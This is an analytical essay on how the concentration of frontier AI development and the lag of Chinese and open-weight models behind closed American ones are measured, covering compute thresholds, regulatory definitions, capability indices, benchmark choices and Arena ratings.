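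Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* defines a frontier model as one that was among the ten largest by training compute when it was released. This definition also moves over time, but a single outlier affects it less. It works well for tracking how fast the frontier grows, but because the top ten always contains ten models, it can't show whether the frontier is crowded.

A relative threshold also requires an estimate of the largest training run, and that estimate is missing for 2026. If the largest run used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, a developer needs 5 × 10^25 FLOP to count as near the frontier, but if an undisclosed run reached 5 × 10^27, the developer would need 5 × 10^26. The number of developers with a run at least a tenth the size of the largest is the better indicator of concentration, but nobody outside the laboratories can currently calculate it with much confidence.

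### Models, versions and developers

The 33 models on Epoch AI's list come from only 12 organisations. OpenAI has eight, Google six and Anthropic five, while Aramco, ByteDance, Huawei and Nvidia have one each. The total can rise because a thirteenth organisation joins or because OpenAI trains a ninth model, but only the first means that more organisations can train models this large. Epoch AI estimates that a laboratory with the equivalent of a million H100s could carry out dozens of GPT-4-sized training runs at once, so a single company could double the count by itself.

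Anyone counting models also has to decide when a new version is a new model. In its projection, Epoch AI counts only models that involve a new training run above the threshold. It doesn't count DeepSeek-R1 separately because DeepSeek made it by training DeepSeek-V3 further. This seems right for a measure of who can afford a very large run, although it leaves out R1, which had much more influence than V3.

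The rule is hard to apply consistently when companies keep their methods secret. Epoch AI's list has separate entries for GPT-4o, o1 and o3, but its analysis of OpenAI's spending assumes that the o-series models were built from GPT-4o and its smaller version. If so, applying the rule strictly would remove two models from OpenAI's total. The number of organisations would stay at 12, which is another reason to prefer counting organisations over counting models.

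The number of organisations counted depends on the threshold. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) puts the cost of developing a cutting-edge model in the billions of dollars and counts only five companies that have been able to spend that much. It describes three of the five as getting little for their money. This is a commentator's judgement rather than a dataset, but it suggests how much smaller the count gets when the threshold rises with the frontier.

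### Who counts under the law

People often borrow definitions of a frontier model or developer from laws that use compute thresholds, although those laws were never meant to measure concentration. The definitions differ in ways that change the number of developers counted.

The EU's AI Act applies to models, and a company that provides a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has extra obligations. Epoch AI cites EU guidelines that treat a modified model as a new one if the modification used more than a third of the original training compute.

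California's SB 53 defines a "frontier developer" as one that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, including those used for any later fine-tuning. The law puts heavier duties on "large" frontier developers, those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. New York's RAISE Act uses the same compute threshold. The version the legislature passed in 2025 also had a test based on how much a developer had spent on compute, which later amendments replaced with a revenue test like California's.

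On Epoch AI's list, 12 organisations are above the European threshold. Only two, xAI and Anthropic, are above the American one, or three if GPT-4.5 used as much compute as its hardware suggests. A count of frontier developers under the AI Act could therefore be at least four times the count under SB 53, even in the same month.

The number of organisations with legal duties differs from the number of developers above the threshold. Kumar and Manning point out that neither the EU nor the US would regulate a model that its developer offers only in another country, such as China. They also think the AI Act may not cover video generators, three of which are on Epoch AI's list, or models already on the market in August 2025. But companies that modify someone else's model could raise the number.

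The revenue test adds a rough indicator of economic size, which the compute threshold lacks. But $500 million is also a fixed threshold, so more companies will pass it as the industry grows, whether or not the leaders' share of revenue falls.

Both kinds of law also leave out inference, the computation a model does when people use it. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that none of the compute-threshold rules it reviews attaches any obligation to inference. It cites work by Pistillo and Villalobos on four ways a developer can get frontier capabilities while staying below a training threshold. The developer can fine-tune a smaller existing model, reuse parts of existing models, expand an existing model into a larger one, or let the model do far more computation when it answers. *Beyond Training* concludes that thresholds are still useful for picking out models that deserve a closer look. But a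 count of developers above a training threshold misses those that get frontier capabilities in any of these four ways.

### When compute and capability come apart

DeepSeek is the best-known example. DeepSeek-V3 has 37 billion active parameters, and DeepSeek trained it on about 15 trillion tokens. The formula gives

6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

which is a third of the EU's threshold and less than a hundredth of Epoch AI's estimate for Grok-3. V3 is accordingly missing from the list of models above 10^25 FLOP. The further training that turned V3 into R1 would have had to use twice as much compute as V3 itself to bring the total to the threshold, which is very unlikely.

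A relative threshold wouldn't have caught it either. When R1 came out in January 2025, a tenth of the largest run on Epoch AI's list was 5 × 10^24 FLOP, and V3 is a little below that too. So in the month when many people first took seriously the idea that Chinese developers could match American ones, every count in this section would have left DeepSeek out. (V3 is close enough to the relative threshold that a modest error in either estimate could reverse this, but it isn't close to the fixed one.)

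Leaving DeepSeek out was correct if the count is meant to measure how many organisations can carry out the very largest training runs. If it is meant to measure how many can produce a model that competes with the best, it missed at least one developer, DeepSeek, which mattered most to the argument.

A company can also improve its models without using more training compute. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that OpenAI very likely trained GPT-5, released in August 2025, with less compute than GPT-4.5, although GPT-5 was better at many useful tasks, such as coding. Every earlier GPT model had used more compute than the one before. Continuing that pattern would have required around 10^27 FLOP for GPT-5's pre-training alone, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*

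Pre-training is the long first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. Post-training then makes the model useful. Most developers used to spend about 100 times as much compute on pre-training as on post-training. Around September 2024, researchers found ways to use post-training to teach models to reason. Epoch AI roughly estimates that these methods could let a developer get the same performance with a tenth of the pre-training compute.

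Epoch AI illustrates this with round numbers. Suppose GPT-4.5 cost $200 million to pre-train and $2 million to post-train. With the new techniques, spending $20 million and $2 million respectively would produce an equally good model for about a ninth of the total. OpenAI could have applied the same techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but this would have required more experiments, data and time, and competitors such as Anthropic were already ahead in coding. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI therefore did as much post-training as it could on a smaller model.

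The usual estimates of compute cover only the final training run, not the experiments that lead up to it, so this doesn't show that OpenAI needed less compute overall. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's spending on compute for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. A small developer could perhaps have afforded GPT-5's final run, but it would have had much more trouble paying for the experiments OpenAI used to work out how to do it. This suggests that counting final runs can make the frontier look more accessible than it is.

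It is also unclear how much compute to count toward a model's total. Epoch AI asks whether a small model's total should include the compute for a large model that the company used to generate its training data. Counting that compute would raise the totals for many models that currently appear to have used little, including those that followers distil from the leaders' models.

GPT-5 was not unusual. Epoch AI notes that in the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the best models used less than three times GPT-4's compute. It estimates that GPT-4 used 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, which would put most of these models below about 6 × 10^25, so a threshold of 10^26 would have missed them. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth used more compute than most of its competitors but didn't clearly outperform the best of them. Epoch AI expected compute to start growing again with GPT-6, because post-training would soon be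 such a large part of the total that expanding it would substantially raise total compute. The reports about Astra's hardware are consistent with this but don't prove it.

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen before, and published figures for OpenAI's own models. The newsletter writer thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a researcher at the evaluation organisation METR who considers it much better than compute alone, since a lot of progress comes from using compute more efficiently. Perplexity would account for the efficiency of a developer like DeepSeek. But it reflects only pre-training, so it has much the same problem with GPT-5 as compute does. OpenAI's figures show little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2,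 although GPT-5.2 came out almost three years later and was far more capable. Results also depend on the test text and on how each developer divides text into tokens, which makes it hard to compare companies.

Another option is to define frontier developers by what their models can do instead of by inputs. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) counts a model or system as frontier AI if it is no more than a year behind the best on a broad range of general benchmarks. It cites a similar definition from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, under which a model has to outperform everything that has been in wide use for at least 12 months. Either definition would very probably have included DeepSeek in January 2025 and OpenAI with GPT-5, whatever their training compute. But applying a 12-month limit requires measuring how many months behind each developer is.

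## Measuring the lag in months

OpenAI released o1-preview, the first of its reasoning models, on 12 September 2024, and DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025. On several benchmarks, o1-preview was the first closed model to reach certain scores and R1 was the first open-weight model to reach them. The releases were 130 days apart, so open-weight models reached those scores 4.3 months after closed models. Raschka also finds a 130-day lag for R1, using Artificial Analysis's index.

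The backward-looking lag for January 2025 is 4.3 months, because closed models had been at R1's level for that long when it came out. The forward-looking lag for September 2024 is the same 4.3 months, because open-weight developers took that long to match o1-preview. Nobody could have known the forward-looking lag in September, which is why most published lags are backward-looking and why a forward-looking lag for today's best model is always a forecast.

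A backward-looking lag leaves out every gap that is still open. Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag of 93 days in December 2026, for example, doesn't include the time that open-weight models would still need to match the best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2. If Fable 5.2 had scored 468 instead of 368, Kimi's lag would still have been 93 days. A sudden jump by the leader affects the lag only later, if followers take unusually long to match it.

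Counting unclosed gaps at their present age would make recent gaps look short next to those of earlier years, because a gap that opened last month can't be more than a month old, however long it eventually lasts. The analysis of 17 benchmarks described earlier therefore counts only gaps that an open-weight model has closed, and dates each one to that model's release.

If the leader and follower improve at the same steady rate, the two lags are equal, because the horizontal distance between parallel lines is the same at every height. If the follower improves more slowly, the forward-looking lag is longer than the backward-looking one.

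### Reading dates off a capability index

A single benchmark gives a lag for only one kind of task. To get a general figure, someone has to combine benchmarks that differ in difficulty and that not every model has taken. Item response theory, which psychologists developed for scoring exams, can do this. It estimates how able each student is and how hard each question is at the same time. The pseudonymous commentator scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, explains how Epoch AI applies it to whole benchmarks in the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), its single capability score per model. In symbols:

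predicted score of model m on benchmark b = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

C is the model's capability, and D and α are the benchmark's difficulty and slope. The function σ turns any number into a fraction between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, and the slope determines how fast scores rise with capability. Epoch AI fits all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, choosing the values that best reproduce the models' actual scores.

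Suppose two models have capabilities of 150 and 158, and two invented benchmarks both have a slope of 0.1. If the first benchmark has a difficulty of 150, the models should score 50% and 69%. If the second has a difficulty of 120, they should score 95% and 98%. The same difference in capability produces a gap of 19 percentage points on the hard benchmark and under 3 on the easy one. A simple average of percentages would therefore make a follower look closer as benchmarks became too easy, and the ECI corrects for this.

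CAISI uses a simpler version, in which the units are individual tasks and there is no slope:

probability that model i solves task j = σ(θ_i − δ_j)

Here θ is the model's capability and δ is the task's difficulty. CAISI rescales the results so that 200 extra points triple the odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 has 1,260 points and DeepSeek V4 Pro has 800, so GPT-5.5's odds are about 12.5 times as high. On a task that V4 Pro has an even chance of solving, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time.

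Neither scale measures time, so calculating a lag in months requires finding when the leader had the follower's capability. CAISI plots each model's capability against its release date and fits one straight line to the best American models and another to the best Chinese ones. The horizontal distance between the lines is about 8 months, close to the 8.5 months between the releases of GPT-5 and V4.

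Both methods assume that one number can describe a model's capability reasonably well. If a follower matches the leader in mathematics but is a year behind in cyber tasks, the index gives it an intermediate lag that is wrong for both.

### When a follower counts as level

Capability scores are estimates, so measuring the lag means deciding whether a follower that scores just below an older model has caught up with it. Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, scored 128.05 in Epoch AI's October 2025 data. GPT-4o, released 71 days earlier, scored 128.42, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best closed model at the time, scored 130.00. Going by the scores alone, Llama was 71 days behind, which is also Raschka's figure. But Epoch AI considered it level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with no lag, because the difference between their scores wasn't statistically significant.

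Using this rule, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models had trailed by an average of 3.5 months since January 2023, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. Epoch rounds this to 3 months in its headline. The average capability gap was 7 ECI points, with an interval of 0 to 14.

In May 2026, Epoch AI put the lag at four months and the gap at 8 points, with an interval of 7 to 11. These two figures don't seem to fit together. Epoch AI also finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that rate

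8 points ÷ 14 points a year × 12 ≈ 7 months

At 15 points a year, the lag would be 6.4 months. Epoch AI says the average gap is similar to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

Most of the discrepancy comes from the rule for catching up. Epoch AI repeatedly draws random samples from its benchmark scores and recalculates the index each time. If an open-weight model comes out ahead of an older closed model in at least 5% of the samples, Epoch AI counts it as having caught up. If the rule instead required the open-weight model's best estimate to be higher, the average lag would be six months instead of four. The small remaining discrepancy isn't surprising, because the frontier moves in jumps and the study covers only five months.

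Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, had an ECI of 151.6. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released the previous November, had 153.5, and OpenAI's best models from December had about 154. On best estimates, K2.6 was behind all of these models, so its lag was more than five months. If the differences weren't significant, K2.6 was level with them, and its lag was only 2.5 months, measured from 5 February, when Anthropic and OpenAI released better models.

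A lenient rule keeps noise from counting as a real lag, but its errors always favour the follower. It also makes it easier for a less-tested model to count as level with a better one, because its score is more uncertain. Six months therefore seems a better central estimate than four.

The change from three months to four is weak evidence that the gap is growing. The later figure is well inside the earlier one's interval, and Epoch AI changed its averaging method between the two. In October it averaged the time open-weight models had taken to reach each level of capability, whereas in May it averaged how far behind the best open-weight model was on each day.

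Epoch AI's comparison of the two countries gives a longer lag. Since 2023, Chinese models have trailed American ones by 7 months on average, with a range of 4 to 14 months. Epoch AI treated two models as equal only if they were within one ECI point of each other, a stricter rule than in the open-weight studies. It also averaged over days, which gives a lot of weight to the 14 months between GPT-4's release and May 2024, when a Chinese model first matched it. The dataset runs to about the end of 2025, and no Chinese model in it had passed OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025.

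### Starting and stopping a clock

The other method uses individual benchmarks instead of a capability index. The 17-benchmark analysis sets thresholds on each benchmark, usually every 5 percentage points, and measures the time between the first closed model crossing a threshold and the first open-weight model crossing it. Each pair of crossings gives one measurement of the lag, and smoothing about 110 of these measurements produces a trend.

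The measured lag is accurate only if someone has tested the right models. It will be too long if nobody ran a benchmark on the open-weight model that would have crossed a threshold first. The analysis therefore discards a measurement if a missing model would probably have changed it substantially. Claude Opus 4.7 made most of these judgements, and the human writers overruled it in several cases, always to keep a measurement it had rejected. Luck can also affect which model crosses first. Benchmarks usually test more closed models than open-weight ones, which gives closed models more chances of a lucky early crossing and makes the lag look longer.

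The method can also give a longer lag than an index would for the same release. Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag on Artificial Analysis's index was 64 days when Moonshot published its weights. But the model had also passed the older Fable 5, which had come out 148 days before those weights. If no other open-weight model had reached Fable 5's score first, the gap would be 4.9 months with a threshold at that score and 2.1 months with one at K3.1 Pro's own score. Both are correct, since the longer gap measures how long only closed models had reached Fable 5's level and the shorter one measures how far behind K3.1 Pro was at release.

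### Public and private tests

In the 17-benchmark analysis, the lag was 8 to 10 months on private tests and 4 to 6 months on public ones. The obvious explanation is that developers prepare their models for the public tests. The blogger gleech, who has looked at why the best Chinese models see so little use, suggests that these models may also generalise less well to tasks they haven't seen, and mentions that the score of Yi, an older Chinese model, dropped on fresh data.

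But the private and public tests also differ in content. The private group includes abstract puzzles, research-level mathematics and METR's measure of the length of tasks a model can complete. The public group includes older tests of school mathematics and general knowledge. The analysis's reasoning category, which has the largest gap, consists of three private benchmarks and no public ones. So the analysis can't show how much of the extra lag comes from secrecy and how much from the kind of task.

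Developers also reported several of the public scores for their own models, which could make followers look better or worse depending on whose reporting was more generous. Some of the private tests aren't completely private. For example, testing a closed model on the ARC-AGI puzzles requires sending the puzzles to its developer's servers. If that helped closed models, the private benchmarks exaggerate the gap.

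DeepSeek V4 Pro is the best case for comparing tests, because so many people have measured it:

- On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, it was about 2 months behind.
- On the version of Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index in use in June 2026, it was 2.2 months behind, according to yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*
- On the UK AI Security Institute's short cyber tasks, it was 5 months behind.
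- On CAISI's tests, it was about 8 months behind.

All four lags are measured back from the same model, so almost all of the difference must come from the tests and how people combined them.

On six of the nine benchmarks in CAISI's results table, V4 was at most 7 percentage points behind GPT-5.5. It was 33 to 39 points behind on the other three: the private programming test PortBench, the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, and a set of hacking challenges called CTF-Archive-Diamond. CAISI's longer estimate of the lag therefore depends heavily on these three benchmarks and their weights.

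CAISI gives equal weight to each of its five domains, and to each benchmark within a domain. The hacking challenges are the only cyber test in the table and ARC-AGI-2 is the only test of abstract reasoning, so each gets a fifth of the weight. PortBench is one of two software engineering tests, so it gets a tenth. These are the three tests on which V4 did worst, and together they account for half the weight. The trend line uses 16 benchmarks, so its weights may differ somewhat. The weighting isn't improper, since CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results, but giving mathematics and science more weight would produce a shorter lag from the same scores.

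One commenter in an online discussion titled *Chinese AI models are ~8 months behind and falling further behind* says the result could mean either that DeepSeek tuned V4 for public benchmarks or that the US government has found that American models do best on tests only it can run. The commenter would not be surprised if a Chinese government evaluation reached the opposite conclusion, because small choices in setting up a test can favour one model.

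This objection applies to PortBench but much less to ARC-AGI-2, which an independent foundation developed. CAISI also ran V4 itself, on rented chips with DeepSeek's recommended settings, and checked the setup by reproducing DeepSeek's published score on a science benchmark. That rules out a badly broken setup, but V4 could still have underperformed on long programming tasks, where CAISI used the same standard tools for every model. V4's score on the hacking challenges is partly an estimate, because CAISI ran only some of them and used the statistical model to fill in the rest.

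### The lag on cyber tasks

The British evidence is useful because it comes from a different government and different tests. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, reports results on 70 short tasks. A technically minded beginner could do some of them, but eight need an expert with over ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. V4 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, which was released five months earlier. Zhipu's GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model AISI tested, matched the best closed models from four months earlier at every level of difficulty.

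AISI also ran simulated attacks on whole networks. One of these has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. V4 did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and wasn't among the best cyber models even when it was new. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has few such simulations, and because a model might get stuck because it plans poorly over long tasks, not because it lacks cyber skill. It also says it probably underestimated the open-weight models slightly, since it made no special effort to get the best out of them.

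AISI based its estimate of 4 to 7 months on these results, but the estimate doesn't include the gap that opened in April 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in cyber capability that AISI had recorded. Open-weight models had not yet matched those two. GLM-5.2 had matched models from before the jumps, and AISI warns that this doesn't predict how soon an open-weight model will match the newer ones.

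CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 is consistent with this. It found that the model probably had the strongest cyber capabilities of any open-weight release up to then, but was well below the best closed American models. The 6-to-7-month lag that Epoch AI reported in October is for the next version, GLM-5.3, on a version of the ECI for cyber tasks. That lag could mean followers were struggling to match the April jump, or it could just reflect a different set of tests, since it is within AISI's earlier range.

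The lag isn't especially long for cyber tasks. In September, Epoch AI reported that open-weight models were also about seven months behind at reasoning from photographs of half-built IKEA furniture, a task few developers can have spent much time preparing for.

### Kimi K3 by every method

The measured lag of Moonshot's Kimi K3, announced on 16 July 2026, ranges from zero to 11 months. Most of the figures below come from scaling01, and the Progress Index figure comes from Raschka.

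| Method | Closed models with similar results | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Arena votes on front-end coding | None ahead of K3 | 0 |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, nearest models | Between Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 | 1.2 to 1.6 |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, trend lines | – | 2.9 |
| Artificial Analysis Progress Index | – | 3.1 |
| ECI, nearest models | Between GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 | 4.4 to 5.3 |
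| ECI, trend lines | – | 6.1 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) alone | Behind GPT-5.2 Pro | More than 7 |
| ECI, forward to Mythos Preview at Moonshot's rate | – | 8.6 |
| ECI, forward to Mythos Preview at the overall Chinese rate | – | 11 |

The models nearest to K3 on the Intelligence Index were Opus 4.8, which scored lower and was 49 days (1.6 months) old, and Fable 5, which scored higher and was 37 days (1.2 months) old. The trend lines give longer lags because they average over earlier Chinese releases, which were further behind. They would be the better guide if K3 was a lucky outlier rather than a sign of lasting improvement.

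Scaling01 prefers the ECI for measuring general capability. The Intelligence Index uses hand-chosen weights, with 58% going to agent tasks and short programming problems, so Scaling01 considers it a good measure of everyday usefulness but a poor one of overall ability. This argument is reasonable, though the ECI also depends on which benchmarks people have run. Raschka's longer figure comes from the same testing firm's Progress Index, which has a fixed scale so that people can compare models over time. He also starts from the day Moonshot published its model's weights, which it had promised for the end of July, so up to two weeks of his 3.1 months are the wait for the download.

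The ECI figure is much less certain than it looks. Epoch AI hadn't published a score for K3, so scaling01 calculated a preliminary score of 155.5 from a handful of benchmarks, using some results from Epoch AI and some from Moonshot. In Epoch AI's table from May, GPT-5.3-Codex has 155.9, so K3 would be just below it instead of just above. That makes the lag 5.3 months and removes the lower end of scaling01's range. But Epoch AI's scores move by as much as this 0.4-point difference whenever it refits the index.

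The range of 4.4 to 5.3 months gives only the ages of the two nearest models and isn't a confidence interval. K3's ECI score has a 90% interval of 153.9 to 158.2. At the bottom of that interval, K3 would have matched OpenAI's models from December 2025 and been about 7 months behind. At the top, it would have been almost level with GPT-5.5 and less than 3 months behind. Scaling01 had earlier predicted an ECI of 158.3 from K3's Intelligence Index score, which would also mean a lag of just under 3 months.

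The forward-looking figures need the most care. They measure the time from 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and gave access to selected partners, to the date when Chinese models should match it. Scaling01 estimated Mythos Preview's ECI at 161, with an interval of 158 to 166, by converting a score from Anthropic's own version of the index. Moonshot's scores had been rising by 13.8 points a year, and at that rate they would reach 161 on 23 December 2026, 8.6 months after 7 April.

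More than three of those months had already passed when Moonshot announced K3. The remaining wait was 5.3 months, the same as the backward-looking lag on the ECI. The two figures match because Moonshot's scores were rising at almost the same rate as the frontier, and the gap in months between two parallel lines is the same whether it is measured forward or backward.

The measured lag also depends on which model is the target. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, with an ECI of 160. Moonshot's trend reaches 160 near the end of November, 5.6 months after that release. So most of the difference between 5.3 and 8.6 months comes from choosing Mythos Preview as the target, which a few organisations could use two months before anything similar was on sale. Someone worried about what Anthropic could do with Mythos Preview has good reason to choose it, but the result isn't comparable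 with a backward-looking lag between public releases.

The 11-month figure also assumes that Chinese models as a group keep improving more slowly than Moonshot's have. Its 90% interval, 8.7 to 14.4 months, treats Mythos Preview's score as exact, so the true uncertainty is larger.

### Where most of the spread comes from

Published estimates of the lag still differed by a factor of two at the end of 2026. Raschka's figure for early December was 3 months. 80,000 Hours used dozens of tests and put the best Chinese models 6.5 months behind, and ChinaTalk gave 6 to 7 months. A few months earlier, the Tom's Hardware article *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* had reported an estimate from Mozilla.

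All of these estimates are backward-looking. They also compare nearly the same models, because the best Chinese models are mostly open-weight and the best open-weight model in December was Chinese. The direction of measurement and the choice between a national and an open-weight comparison therefore can't explain much of the disagreement. Most of it must come from the tests and the rules for interpreting them.

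The choice of tests affects the measured lag most, changing V4's from 2 months to 8 and K3's from about 1.5 to 5. In the 17-benchmark analysis, private tests roughly doubled the lag, adding about four months, but part of that increase probably comes from harder or less familiar tasks. The choice of tests can also reverse the trend. On yaroslavvb's reading of the Intelligence Index, the gap peaked at 9.8 months with DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024 and then shrank to between 2 and 3.5 months. In the 17-benchmark analysis, the gap was smallest in January 2025, when R1 came out, and has grown since.

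A current index can give a misleading history because it scores old models on tasks that hardly anyone was trying to solve at the time. The Intelligence Index, for example, uses today's hard benchmarks, on which older models all get low scores, and it puts V3 level with Claude 3 Opus, a model released nearly ten months earlier. On the ECI, V3 was well above Claude 3 Opus, and the first closed models to beat V3 had come out only 3.4 months before it.

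Revisions to an index can have a similar effect. In late November 2026, Tom's Hardware reported scores of 65 for Fable 5.2 and 47 for K3.1 Pro on the Intelligence Index, shortly after Artificial Analysis added tests on which Chinese models did slightly worse. Some of the apparent decline since the summer therefore comes from the revision. The article's nine-month figure is a projection, so it doesn't belong in a list of measured lags.

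The rule for deciding when a follower has caught up comes next, and it made a difference of about two months in Epoch AI's May study. The direction of measurement can add three months or more, as it does for K3, but mainly when the public can't use the target model or the follower is improving more slowly than the leader.

Before mid-2024, comparing countries gave a very different lag from comparing open-weight and closed models, because Meta's Llama models kept open-weight releases closer to the frontier than Chinese ones. Since then, limiting the 17-benchmark analysis to Chinese models has barely changed its results. The distinction could matter again if American companies put more effort into open-weight models or Chinese companies stop publishing theirs. In December 2026, the best American open-weight model was Amazon's Ergo, which Raschka put 177 days behind the closed frontier, almost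 twice as far behind as Kimi K3.1 Pro.

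## What a leaderboard gap means

DeepSeek-R1 came out 130 days after the first closed model at its level. In February 2025, R1 had an Arena rating of 1,400, 5 points below the best American model. With a 5-point gap, voters should prefer the American model about 51% of the time. A model can therefore be four months behind another and have almost the same rating, because a rating gap measures how often people prefer one model's answers and has no fixed relationship to time.

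### From votes to ratings

Arena's ratings come from users' votes between pairs of anonymous answers, with ties allowed. Simply averaging each model's win rate would be unfair, since some models face stronger opponents than others. Arena instead uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method for ranking players from the results of their matches. It gives every model a rating R and assumes that the result depends only on the difference between the two ratings. On the scale that Arena borrows from chess,

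expected win rate of A against B = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(R_A − R_B)/400))

so a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1. Arena chooses the ratings that make the votes it has collected as likely as possible. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model*, explain that it counts each win as two wins and each tie as one win and one loss, which makes a tie worth half a win to each side.

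For the 39 points between Claude Opus 4.6 and ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview in March 2026, the formula gives

1 / (1 + 10^(−39/400)) ≈ 0.56

Opus should therefore get about 56% of the votes, counting ties as half. If a quarter of the votes were ties, it would win about 43% of the time and lose about 32%.

The size of a gap on Arena depends partly on what people ask. Huang and colleagues mention poetry and film recommendations among the common topics. If two models both handle most prompts well, votes will depend largely on taste, and the win rate will stay close to 50% even if one model is much better at difficult work. A small gap is therefore good evidence that ordinary users would accept either model, but weak evidence that the two are equally capable.

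### The scores of March 2026

These are the best ratings by company in Stanford HAI's AI Index, with the win rates that the formula gives:

| Company | Rating | Points behind Anthropic | Anthropic's expected win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1,503 | – | – |
| xAI | 1,495 | 8 | 51% |
| Google | 1,494 | 9 | 51% |
| OpenAI | 1,481 | 22 | 53% |
| ByteDance | 1,464 | 39 | 56% |
| Zhipu | 1,454 | 49 | 57% |
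| Alibaba | 1,449 | 54 | 58% |
| DeepSeek | 1,424 | 79 | 61% |
| Mistral | 1,416 | 87 | 62% |
| Meta | 1,335 | 168 | 72% |

The leader is 22 points ahead of the fourth company. In the AI Index's list of top companies, it is 79 points ahead of the sixth, DeepSeek. But that list is selective and leaves out ByteDance and Zhipu, whose scores appear elsewhere in the same chapter. With them included, Zhipu is sixth and the gap is 49 points. The longer list is a better basis for arguments about concentration, and it has six companies within 50 points of the top instead of four.

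The field has become closer. In early 2023, OpenAI's best model had 1,322 points and Google's had 1,117, so OpenAI's should have beaten Google's about 76% of the time.

### Why a percentage gap is meaningless

Stanford HAI gives the 39-point gap as 2.7%. This figure has no meaning, because the zero on Arena's scale is arbitrary. The formula uses only differences, so adding the same number to every rating changes none of its predictions. Someone therefore has to fix one rating by choice. According to Huang and colleagues, Arena gives 1,114 points to Mixtral 8x7B, an older open-weight model. In their own analysis they give it 0, which would do just as well:

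| Scale | Opus 4.6 | Dola-Seed | Gap in points | Gap in per cent | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 1,503 | 1,464 | 39 | 2.7% | 56% |
| 1,000 added to every rating | 2,503 | 2,464 | 39 | 1.6% | 56% |
| Mixtral set to 0 | 389 | 350 | 39 | 11.1% | 56% |

The AI Index also uses percentages for the gap between closed and open-weight models, which fell from 15.2% in May 2023 to 0.5% in August 2024 and then rose to 3.3% in March 2026. In points, the gap was 174, then 7, then 49. The best closed model's expected win rate against the best open-weight model fell from 73% to 51% and then rose to 57%. The trend is real, but its size is much easier to judge from the win rates.

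The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) has the same limitation. Epoch AI fixes its scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150, so a gap is meaningful in ECI points but not as a percentage.

### A gap of 3% in October and 28% in November

LiveBench, a benchmark scored out of 100, has a real zero, since a model that gets everything wrong scores 0. Mint reports that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 in Bloomberg Intelligence's comparison of early October 2026, while Anthropic's model scored 83.4. The difference of 2.3 points is about 3% of either score, which is the figure the headline used. It is equally correct to say that DeepSeek's model lost 14% more points than Anthropic's (18.9 versus 16.6).

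In late November, Tom's Hardware reported that the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47 points on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65, a gap of 28%. Most of the difference between this gap and the one in the earlier report probably comes from the tests, rather than from Chinese developers falling far behind within two months.

One possible cause is saturation, which happens when a test becomes too easy to separate the best models. How much it contributes depends on how the questions vary in difficulty. If LiveBench's questions were all about equally hard, DeepSeek's odds of success would be 4.3 to 1 and Anthropic's 5 to 1. On a harder test where Anthropic's model scored 65, the same ratio of odds would put DeepSeek's at 61, far above 47. If instead both models always solved the same three quarters of LiveBench, they would have scored about 24% and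 34% on the remaining quarter, a relative gap of 27%. Both cases fit the two averages, so we can't tell from the averages how much of the gap saturation hides.

The choice of tests also differs. Artificial Analysis combines nine tests, giving equal weight to knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge. Several of the tests require long pieces of work and have strict scoring. In one test of office tasks, which has private questions, a model gets no credit for a task if it breaks a rule while doing it. A science test uses only a hard subset of its 70 questions. These tests leave more room for differences between strong models.

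The largest knowledge-work test, with 15% of the total weight, relies partly on three AI judges (Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash) to compare pairs of submissions. Artificial Analysis uses several judges to reduce bias towards any one family of models, but all three are American, so the panel might still favour American styles of answer. The test produces a chess-style rating, which Artificial Analysis converts into a score by subtracting 500 and dividing by 2,000. A lead of 100 rating points therefore adds 0.75 points to the index. Both numbers in the conversion are choices too, so part of this index also has an arbitrary zero.

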